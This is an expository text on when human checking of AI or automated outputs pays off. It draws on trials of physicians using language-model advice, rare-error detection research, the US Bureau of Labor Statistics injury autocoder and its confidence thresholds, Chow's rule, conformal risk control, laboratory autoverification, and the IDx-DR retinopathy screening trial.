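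Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only when participants were told how they had done. Someone who keeps hearing that there was nothing to find learns to expect nothing, and a person who reviews AI drafts may learn the same thing if they are told each time that the draft was fine.

The size of the effect may differ between searching an image and checking a report for a wrong figure. But if the effect occurs at all with AI output, a trial in which half the outputs are wrong will overstate how well people catch errors at work. Using the visual-search figures, a $5 check and a $500 loss, the break-even error rate is 1.1% with the detection rate from such a trial and 1.4% with the detection rate when errors are rare.

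### Physicians who saw wrong advice from a language model

A randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested whether training protects people from a chatbot's errors. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

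Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The physicians' top-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. An error in half the cases is a very high rate. If errors are harder to notice when they are rare, the trial may understate how often physicians would follow a given wrong recommendation in practice.

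Many AI systems now cite sources so that users can verify an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers used Llama-4 Scout, a now outdated model, to build CORA, an assistant that looks up passages in medical texts and cites them with its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

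The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the difference may partly reflect which questions were confusing. Still, a passage about the right disease can evidently persuade a specialist even when it doesn't prove the answer.

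The published counts also show that final decisions were wrong more often after the physicians' review (17.4%) than they would have been if the physicians had accepted every answer from CORA (12.5%). CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, a detection rate of 34%. In 67 other decisions, CORA was right and the physician's final answer was wrong, mostly because the physician had stuck to a mistaken first answer.

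The participants answered exam-style questions without a patient in front of them and were told not to look anything up, so they compared CORA's answer mainly with their own memory. The result therefore doesn't mean that clinics should remove physicians, but it does fit earlier trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians working with language models did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

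Wrong advice caused less harm in a randomised trial of an AI system, not a chatbot, that helps pathologists read lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists had the tissue image in front of them, which is much better evidence than what someone remembers from a textbook.

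Lay users can make mistakes even when the model they are using can answer correctly on its own. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models, now outdated, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. For such a task, a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to the error rate that remains when people use it.

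### What a weaker check does to the break-even rate

If a check costs $5 and a missed error costs $500, the break-even error rate is 1.25% when the checker catches 80% of errors and 2.5% when the checker catches 40%. Between those two rates, whether checking saves money depends on how many errors the checker catches. The table shows the average cost per output of an AI system that is wrong 2% of the time, assuming that repairs cost nothing.

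| Who checks | Price of the check | Loss from missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| A checker who notices 40% | $5 | $6 | $11 |
| A checker who notices 80% | $5 | $2 | $7 |

Some people conclude from such figures that a useless check should be dropped. An organisation with the weaker checker would save $1 per output by doing so, and it would no longer have reason to believe that someone was catching the errors. The other conclusion is that the organisation needs a better check. Raising the detection rate to 80% would save $4 per output, and even at $7 instead of $5, the better check would be worth more than no check. If the AI's error rate fell below 1.25%, though, even the better checker would not be worth $5.

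The detection rate may also fall because the AI has improved. Suppose each missed error costs $500, and a checker notices 80% of errors when 5% of outputs are wrong but only 40% when 2% are. The check prevents $20 in losses per output before the improvement and $4 after it. An organisation that still assumed an 80% detection rate might keep paying for a check that cost more than it saved. If it noticed the fall, it could stop checking or try to restore the checker's attention. Returning to 80% detection would prevent another $4 in losses per output.

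The basic formula assumes that a checker never rejects a correct output, which was plainly untrue of the physicians who used CORA. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that a checker wrongly overrules, and suppose that doing so costs as much as missing an error. With free repairs, checking pays when

*p* > (*c* + *fL*) / ((*d* + *f*)*L*).

If the checker in the first example notices 80% of errors but also spoils 1% of correct outputs, the break-even rate rises from 1.25% to about 2.5%, about as much as if the detection rate were halved. For the physicians, *d* was 34% and *f* was about 10%, so even a free review would have reduced errors only if CORA had been wrong more than 24% of the time.

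*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which an aid recommended manoeuvring left or right. Users followed 75.3% of its correct recommendations and 56.6% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they rejected a quarter of the correct ones. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect a machine to be flawless. Checkers who compare an output with a source instead of their own opinion should wrongly reject fewer correct outputs.

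### Planted errors, delays and displayed uncertainty

If people miss errors because they expect none, one remedy is to give them more errors to find. Airports do something similar with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener it was fictitious as soon as they spot it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard get more training.

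In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss fewer rare targets when known targets are added to a search. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays with known targets for every 250 real displays, and told the students after each added display where the target had been. Students found more of the real targets in these blocks, with no significant rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

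The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When participants looked for both a T and an O, more planted Ts helped them find Ts. Planting wrong figures in AI-written reports may therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong figures but no better at noticing a missing warning. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

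Planted errors also take time to read. At Becker and colleagues' ratio, they would raise the cost of a $5 check to $6 per real output. For the AI system that is wrong 2% of the time, the check would then be worth its cost only if it caught more than 60% of errors. Unlike the other remedies, planted errors let an organisation measure its own reviewers' detection rate, whether or not they improve reviewers' attention, though perhaps only for errors of the planted kind.

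Making people slow down has worked less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay reduced the low-prevalence effect, so a delay may help without solving the problem. With AI advice, Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accept a suggestion can reduce overreliance. But people can also respond to the extra effort by following all advice less often, whether it is good or bad. Blanchard and colleagues interpret a study by Bo and colleagues in roughly this way. The study tested three remedies on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems with a language model: a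 disclaimer, highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high, and advice that implied its answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not improve people's judgment of when to rely on the model.

Telling users how uncertain a machine is seems more useful when the stated uncertainty matches its real accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which users got better at separating right answers from wrong ones once the model's wording matched its actual confidence. But when Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an alarm with a middle level for doubtful cases, it was no better overall than a plain on-off alarm. The middle level sped up pilots' responses when their flying task was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

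A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is the cheapest remedy for a company, but Blanchard and colleagues find the evidence for such general warnings weak and mixed. In a trial with medical students, the standard ChatGPT warning did not change how much diagnostic advice they took. Explanations can do harm, because they made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in one large experiment, which seems to conflict with what happened to CORA's users. Perhaps a source makes an answer easier to check but also makes it look already checked. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that state whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

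Few of the experiments Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured checking directly. Most recorded only whether people relied on a wrong answer. People who stop relying on wrong answers may have looked them up and found the mistakes, or they may have become warier of all answers. Only the first raises *d* without also raising *f*.

### A minimum accuracy for nurses

Tajima's study of nursing found that novice nurses doing complex tasks need an AI that is right at least 89% of the time to get fewer than 10% of their decisions wrong, and at least 78% of the time to get fewer than 20% wrong. For the same limits, experienced nurses doing simple tasks need an AI that is right only 81% and 54% of the time.

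No nurses took part. The numbers come from a simulation in which a decision goes wrong when the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it. With *a* for the AI's accuracy, the error rate is

reliance × (1 − *a*).

Reliance is the chance that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice on a complex task, Tajima's coefficients give

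reliance = 0.671 + 0.301*a*.

At an accuracy of 89.4%, reliance is 94%. The AI is wrong 10.6% of the time, and 94% of 10.6% is 10%.

Tajima's result follows mostly from the 10% limit on nurses' errors. If novices followed the AI every time, all its errors would become theirs, so the required accuracy would be exactly 90%. If they followed it 80% of the time, the required accuracy would be 87.5%. The result therefore barely changes when the coefficients do, and its narrow confidence interval, from 88% to 90%, is little reassurance. Tajima chose the 10% limit as one of four illustrative targets, without estimating the consequences of a nursing error.

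The data on reliance come from the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Lu and Yin. Tajima fitted the model to nine average agreement rates from 3,502 online crowdworkers, treating them as people with no clinical experience doing a moderately complex task. The fitted line explains about a third of the variation between the nine averages. None of the experiments varied experience or difficulty in the way the model requires, so Tajima set those effects by judgement, guided by earlier research. Agreement rates also overstate reliance, because people can agree with a machine without relying on it. Someone who ignores the machine and is right 60% of the time will still agree with an 80% accurate machine on 56% of yes-or-no questions, if the person's errors are independent of the machine's.

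The main version of the model also assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. Under that assumption, nurses who always overrode the AI would never make a mistake, so they would have no need for it. Tajima relaxes the assumption in a second version. If novices are right only 60% of the time when they override the AI on complex tasks, the accuracy needed to meet the 10% limit rises from 89.4% to 91.7%. The change is small because the simulated novices rarely override the AI.

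Experienced nurses on simple tasks override the AI much more often, about 43% of the time even when it is perfect. If their own judgement is right 60% of the time, at least 17% of their decisions will be wrong, so no improvement in the AI can get their error rate down to 10%. The physicians who overruled CORA had the same problem to a lesser degree.

Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says they need testing with real nurses. The most important thing to test is probably whether nurses can tell good advice from bad. In the main model, they follow both equally often, but people in the experiments rejected wrong advice more often than right advice. When Tajima made novices on complex tasks half as likely to follow a wrong recommendation in the model, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% fell from 78% to 52%. By the same equation, the accuracy needed for the 10% limit would fall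 from 89% to 78%.

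## Injury records and laboratory results released without a human reader

Unlike Tajima, who had to guess how often nurses would be right when they overrode the AI, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measured how often its own staff were right. It used the results to decide which of a computer's answers to accept in place of theirs.

### Human and computer accuracy in coding injuries

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short written accounts of workplace injuries from employers in its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped and broke an arm while mopping a gym floor. To count such cases, the bureau assigns codes for the worker's occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the part of the body (arm), the event (a fall from slipping),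 the source (the floor) and any secondary source (such as water on the floor). At six codes per account, about 300,000 accounts a year require about 1.8 million codes.

Staff once assigned all of the codes by hand. The bureau's *autocoder*, a program trained on records that staff had already coded, calculates the probability of every possible code from the words in the account of the injury and picks the most likely one.

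To compare the program with the staff, the bureau needed cases with codes it could treat as correct. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau made this "gold standard". It drew 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey and hid their codes. Three experts from different regions coded each case independently, and experts in the national office settled disagreements. The autocoder's training data excluded these cases. Measure then counted how often the autocoder's codes and the staff's original codes matched the gold standard.

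| Type of code | Staff | Earlier autocoder | Neural network (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.7% | 65.8% | 75.8% |

The last column comes from the 2017 paper, whose figures for staff differ by at most 1.6 percentage points. The staff's figures include corrections made by automatic consistency checks and by state and national reviewers, so the human baseline is for work that had already been checked.

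The program got 38% of event codes wrong, while the existing process got 48% wrong. A 38% error rate would make a program useless for most purposes, but the bureau judged this one by whether it did better than people, and set no maximum error rate for either.

Some of the errors occur because a case can fit more than one code. For example, an employer may give a worker's job as "firefighter/paramedic", but the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and coders choose differently. When the experts coded the 1,000 cases, two experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. At least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree, so the experts' average error rate was at least half of 29.6%, or about 15%. Having another expert read every case would therefore leave many errors.

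The comparison also depends on how detailed the codes have to be. Measure repeated the comparison using only the first two digits of each code, which give a broader category. The earlier autocoder then did slightly worse than staff on events (81.4% against 82.1%) and sources (77.1% against 78.7%), though the neural network still beat staff on every type of code. Rare codes are harder for both staff and the neural network. On a score from 0 to 100 that gives every event code equal weight, the neural network got 44 and staff got 32. Someone studying an unusual kind of accident will probably find many more errors than the overall accuracy suggests.

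### How the bureau chose a confidence threshold

The autocoder was fairly well calibrated, so the bureau could use its stated probabilities to decide which cases to leave to people. Measure's procedure for finding the best *confidence threshold*, the level of machine confidence above which the machine's code is used, has four steps:

1. Pick a threshold between 0 and 100%.
2. For each gold-standard case, take the autocoder's code if its confidence is above the threshold, and the staff's code otherwise.
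3. Count how many of the resulting codes are right.
4. Repeat with other thresholds, and keep the one that gives the most right codes.

The following example uses the bureau's totals for correct occupation codes, 743 for the earlier autocoder and 683 for staff, but the breakdown by confidence is invented.

| Autocoder's confidence | Cases | Autocoder right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 500 | 475 | 390 |
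| 70–90% | 200 | 160 | 130 |
| 50–70% | 100 | 60 | 63 |
| Below 50% | 200 | 48 | 100 |

With a threshold of 90%, the autocoder handles the first row and staff handle the rest, which gives 768 correct codes. A threshold of 70% gives 798, and one of 50% gives 795. The best choice is 70%, which also beats using the autocoder alone or staff alone. Someone who compared only the overall accuracies would have given every case to the autocoder and ended up with 55 fewer correct codes.

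The staff in this example are right on only half of the least certain cases, but the autocoder is right on only a quarter. The decision to rely on the machine for a given case should depend on whether it is more likely than a person to get that case right. People's average accuracy doesn't show this, because cases that are hard for a machine are often hard for people too.

At a threshold of 70%, 635 of the 700 accepted codes are right, which is an error rate of about 9%. The rate is well below 30% because most of the accepted codes are well above the threshold, and only those that barely pass have a 30% chance of being wrong.

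The difference between the 50% and 70% thresholds, three codes in 1,000, could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best of many thresholds also makes that threshold look a little better than it is, so a careful organisation would measure its accuracy again on new cases.

### Chow's rule

Measure's procedure is based on the number of correct codes and leaves out the cost of labour. In the example, lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% would add three errors but save staff from coding 100 cases. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule that takes such costs into account.

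Let *q* be the probability that the machine's answer is right, *L* the loss from an error and *R* the total cost of passing the case to a person. Using the machine's answer costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average. The machine's answer is therefore the cheaper choice when

*q* > 1 − *R*/*L*.

People also make mistakes, so *R* includes more than their wages. If a person costs *c* per case and is wrong with probability *e*, then *R* = *c* + *eL*, and the condition becomes

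*q* > 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*.

If labour is free, this means using the machine whenever it is more likely to be right than the person, which is what Measure's procedure aims for. If labour costs money, the accuracy threshold for using the machine is lower. Suppose coding a case by hand costs $1 and a wrong code costs $20. The threshold is then five percentage points below the staff's accuracy. In the third row of the example, staff are right 63% of the time, so the threshold is 58%, and the autocoder should do the work because it is right 60% of the time. If a wrong code cost $100, the threshold would be 62%, and the staff should do the work.

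The 90% threshold for chatbot answers in the example with a $5 check and a $50 loss is the special case where the person checking is never wrong. Chow also proved that, if the machine's probabilities are correct, no other way of choosing the same number of cases to pass on gives fewer errors. The rule does not show whether a machine is overconfident.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a threshold without assuming that the machine's confidence is accurate. The user chooses the highest acceptable average loss, α. For a system that either releases an answer or passes the case to a person, the simplest loss is 1 if it releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The method then works as follows:

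1. Collect *n* cases with known answers that the machine did not learn from.
2. For each threshold, count the cases *k* in which the machine would have released a wrong answer.
3. Use the lowest threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than α.

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the machine releasing a wrong answer on the next case, which is the worst outcome. If the method's assumptions hold, the probability that the next case is both released and wrong is at most α, averaged over the sets of test cases the user might have drawn.

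In the example above, the autocoder would release 65 wrong codes at a threshold of 70% and 105 at 50%. With α at 7%, the 70% threshold passes because 66/1,001 is 6.6%, and the 50% threshold fails because 106/1,001 is 10.6%.

The method mainly assumes exchangeability, which in practice means that new cases come from the same mix as the test cases. The loss must also have an upper limit and must never increase as the threshold rises. The second condition holds here because a higher threshold only withholds answers. If the machine's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the guarantee still holds, but more cases go to people.

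The guarantee limits wrong releases as a share of *all* cases. In the example, 6.5% of all cases are released with a wrong code, but these make up 9.3% of the released cases. As with chatbots, someone who sees only the released answers needs the error rate among those answers. Limiting that rate requires a modified method, because raising a threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of cases, so an autocoder could meet a 7% limit overall while miscoding half of all firefighters.

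A developer could use the same steps to decide when a language model should decline a question, given enough questions with known answers. Even if the model released no wrong answers in the test, a 1% limit would require 99 such questions, and the break-even error rate of one in 3,800 for the question about two medicines would require about 3,800. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would require three times as many, or 11,400. Conformal risk control needs fewer because its limit holds only on average, so an unlucky set of test questions can still produce a threshold that is too low.

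### What happened when the cases changed

The bureau's gold standard came from 2011, but it used the autocoder on injuries from 2014 onwards. It began with occupation codes and added the other types over several years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the share that the autocoder assigned:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Event |
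|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 46% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 81% |

According to the handbook page for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the bureau instructs state and regional staff to review and validate all automatically assigned codes. The threshold therefore determines whether the autocoder or a person proposes a code. The autocoder's accuracy figures don't include any corrections from this review. People in experiments often accept a machine's plausible mistakes, so the review may catch far fewer errors than coding the same cases afresh would.

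The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not explain the drop in 2020. Its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* reports that the autocoder assigned about 85% of all codes in 2019 and about 92% in 2021 and 2022, but gives no figure for 2020.

The pandemic may explain part of the drop, but it doesn't explain why the share of occupation codes fell by 25 points, the most of any type, since a nurse who catches COVID-19 keeps the same occupation code. The classification had no code for COVID-19, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics put these cases under "other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified". The bureau's *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* reports that this code had 20 cases in 2015, the last year with a published estimate before the pandemic, and 390,020 in 2020, a third of all private-industry cases in which someone missed work.

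A new occupational classification is a less likely explanation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* dates it to 2019, when the autocoder still assigned 90% of occupation codes. The bureau also replaced its neural network with a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. A new model needs new thresholds, and cautious ones would have sent more cases to staff. The bureau's supporting statement dates the replacement to 2020, but Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, dates it to 2021, which may be too late to have mattered.

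The fall in 2023 has a clearer cause. That year the bureau adopted a new classification of injuries, and the autocoder had few examples coded under it. The share of all codes assigned automatically fell from 92% to 81%. For occupation codes, whose classification had not changed, the share rose from 83% to 89%, which supports the bureau's explanation. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until enough new examples existed. The setback was much smaller, and the overall share had recovered to 84% while the bureau was still collecting the 2024 survey.

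A confidence threshold gives some protection when cases change. If the machine is less confident about unfamiliar cases, more of them go to people, and managers can see from the drop in automatic coding that something is different. The threshold doesn't help when the machine is confident and wrong. A random sample of 1,000 injuries from 2011 would contain few or no cases like those of 2020, so errors on such cases could hardly affect the measured error rate. Suppose the 2017 neural network, which got 9% of nature codes wrong on the gold standard, had coded everything in 2020 and got half of the COVID-19 cases wrong. Those cases made up a third of the total, so its error rate would have been about 23%. Conformal risk control would not have helped, because a threshold set on the 2011 cases is reliable only if new cases resemble them.

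To deal with unexpected changes, Measure advises moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases to reassess the autocoder continually. The sample is most useful if experts code it without seeing the machine's answers. Otherwise it measures how often the reviewer agrees with the machine, and that rate can stay high while both are wrong. Deming's rule for factory parts depended on similar monitoring.

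### When consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones

The bureau publishes totals, so the direction of its errors matters as well as their number. Suppose 1,000 records describe the worker as "firefighter/paramedic", and the correct codes are 600 firefighters and 400 paramedics. Staff who get 20% of each group wrong turn 120 firefighters into paramedics and 80 paramedics into firefighters. They make 200 errors, but most of these cancel out, and the total of 560 firefighters is only 40 too low. A program that makes half as many errors, but always by coding paramedics as firefighters, produces a total of 700 firefighters, which is 100 too high.

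The program is twice as good as the staff by the human baseline, but the staff's codes would be better for anyone using the totals to decide which workers need protective equipment.

But people's errors don't always cancel out. Oh notes that before the autocoder, staff in different regions coded inconsistently. If one state's coders favor "firefighter" and another's favor "paramedic", the national total may be about right while a comparison between the two states is badly wrong. A single program treats the same words the same way everywhere, which makes such comparisons fairer. But it was trained on the staff's codes, so it can pick up mistakes that most staff shared. The newer models may also inherit bias from the unfiltered internet text that companies first train them on, and Oh lists measuring any such bias as future work. When the bureau replaces a model, the new model's different errors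 can look like a change in injuries.

A consistent error is easier to correct once someone has measured it. If a held-back sample shows that the program codes a quarter of paramedics as firefighters and never makes the opposite mistake, a statistician can divide the 300 recorded paramedics by 0.75 and estimate the true total at 400. The individual records are still wrong, so a researcher who wants to read every paramedic's case would miss some.

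### Automatic release of laboratory results

A wrong laboratory result can harm a patient, and errors in other patients' results do not cancel out that harm. Laboratories nevertheless release many results without a technologist reading them, a practice called *autoverification*. CLSI, which sets standards for medical laboratories, defines it as a process that uses preset criteria to accept or reject results for automatic delivery to a patient data repository.

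Laboratories could release more results automatically than they do. When CLSI published AUTO15, its guideline on designing and validating autoverification systems, the guideline's chair, William Marquardt, said that any laboratory should seriously consider an autoverification rate above 90% as a goal. He said most laboratories either had no autoverification or stopped at rates below 60%. He pointed to a shortage of staff and the skilled labour needed to review results.

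The laboratory rules look for signs of trouble, whereas the injury autocoder estimates the probability that a result is right. A rule for potassium in the blood might release a result only if it lies between 3.0 and 6.0 millimoles per litre, differs from the patient's last result by less than 1.0, and came from the analyser without a warning. A technologist would look at any other result, including a correct one from a very sick patient. These limits are illustrative, and a real laboratory would set its own.

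Fixed rules are easier to test than a learned model. A laboratory can enter results of 2.9, 3.0, 6.0 and 6.1, confirm that the software holds back only 2.9 and 6.1, and test every other limit the same way. This shows that the software follows the rules. The laboratory can also run old results through the full set of rules and compare the software's decisions with those of technologists, who can also miss errors. Neither test can detect a plausible wrong result, such as one produced when someone swaps the blood samples of two healthy patients. A technologist reading the same numbers would usually miss it too, so a human reader adds less here than in injury coding, where a person can reread the account.

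Official limits on test error help show whether a laboratory measures accurately, but they don't set an acceptable rate for releasing wrong results that a reader would have stopped. Under US federal rules, laboratories regularly test samples sent by an outside organisation. A glucose result passes if it is within 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre of the target value, whichever is greater. For potassium, the margin is 0.3 millimoles per litre.

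Laboratories sometimes judge the error rate of automatically released results by complaints from doctors. If a laboratory automatically released 3.5 million reports and no doctor complained, that would be good evidence against frequent, obvious failures. For example, doctors would notice within days if the software released potassium results in the wrong units.

The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence about errors that are hard to see. A complaint requires a doctor to notice that a result is wrong, suspect the laboratory rather than the patient's condition, and take the trouble to report it. If one wrong report in ten led to a complaint, 30 wrong reports would produce three complaints on average, with only a 5% chance of none. If one in 1,000 did, 3,000 wrong reports would produce the same average and the same chance of none. The absence of complaints would then be compatible with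 an error in about one report in 1,200.

The laboratory could learn more by comparing complaints about automatic reports with complaints about similar reports that technologists had read, since doctors would be about equally likely to notice an error in either. It could also retest a random sample of stored specimens, which would find some errors doctors had missed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has little choice but to sample, because a worker whose broken arm is given the wrong code will probably never know.

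## Eye screening by a machine with no doctor reading the images

A doctor who rereads a medical image may see something the software missed, whereas a technologist who rereads a laboratory result usually sees only the number the analyser produced. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised, for the first time, an AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor reviewing the images. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if not treated in time.

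Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph each retina twice and upload the pictures. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the test is negative and the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

### The trial and its pass marks

The *sensitivity* of a test is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, so a test with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten. Its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, so at 90% specificity it wrongly flags one in ten of them.

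Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these by majority vote without seeing the AI's results.

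The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people. The AI flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The specificity adjustment corrects for the trial deliberately recruiting some high-risk patients.

The results exceeded the published pass marks of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But those were the values the researchers assumed when they calculated how many patients to enrol. To pass the formal statistical test, they only had to rule out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%. With 198 patients who had the disease, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have passed. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial showed convincingly that the system catches more than three-quarters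 of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%.

Abràmoff and colleagues say the higher figures reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, as does the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Neither source calculates the figures from the harm of a missed case. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* nevertheless measures a different company's product against the same 85% and 82.5%.

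An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Someone who set a threshold from that result would have expected IDx-DR to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13%. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity partly to novices taking the photographs and partly to a stricter comparison, since the expert readers could see more than twice as much of the retina as the AI could.

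### Missed cases and false alarms among 1,000 patients

A patient with a negative result needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which depends on how common the disease is as well as on the test. Among the 500 trial participants whom the researchers had not recruited for high risk, 97 had the disease, or about 19%. For 1,000 such patients:

1. 190 have the disease and 810 do not.
2. The AI flags 87.2% of the 190, or 166 people, and misses 24.
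3. It clears 90.7% of the 810, or 735 people, and raises a false alarm for 75.
4. In total, 759 people get a negative result. For 24 of them, or 3.2%, it is wrong.

With *v* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *u* for specificity, the chance that a negative is wrong is

*v*(1 − *s*) / (*v*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *v*)*u*).

One minus this number is the *negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that are right. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are right. The same test gives very different values in different populations:

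| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Missed cases | False alarms | Chance that a negative is wrong | Chance that a positive is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 88 | 0.7% | 67% |
| 100 | 13 | 84 | 1.5% | 49% |
| 190 | 24 | 75 | 3.2% | 31% |

For deciding whether a specialist should also review the negative results, the residual error rate, *p*, is the chance that a negative result is wrong. A clinic where few patients have the disease can have a low *p* even if its test misses a large share of those who do.

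### Why the FDA accepted one missed case in eight

According to the FDA's decision summary, a missed case would usually do limited harm because diabetic retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it. Patients should also still see an eye specialist for other conditions, and the specialist would find some of the missed cases. A false alarm does little harm because it leads to an eye examination, which doctors recommend once a year for people with diabetes anyway.

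Most of the cases that IDx-DR missed were also less urgent. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 trial participants, and the AI flagged 37 of them, so 24 of the 25 cases it missed were milder. Scans that measure retinal thickness revealed more sight-threatening disease, and by that standard the AI missed four of 51 cases.

If IDx-DR misses a patient's disease today, it would probably miss it again tomorrow. When the company tested 24 people ten times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. Two screenings in a row would therefore probably miss more than the 1.6% of cases expected if each missed 12.8% independently. A screening a year later is more useful because the disease may have become easier to see. IDx-DR flagged every trial participant whose retinopathy had reached the more advanced grades.

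The other reason for accepting the misses was that many patients were getting no examination at all. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* quotes FDA official Malvina Eydelman as saying that about half of patients do not see their eye doctor every year. If half of the 1,000 patients above had perfect eye examinations, doctors would find 95 of the 190 cases. IDx-DR would find 166 if all 1,000 took the test, and 95 if only 57% did.

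The human baseline was low even for patients who did see a doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same kind of expert grading.

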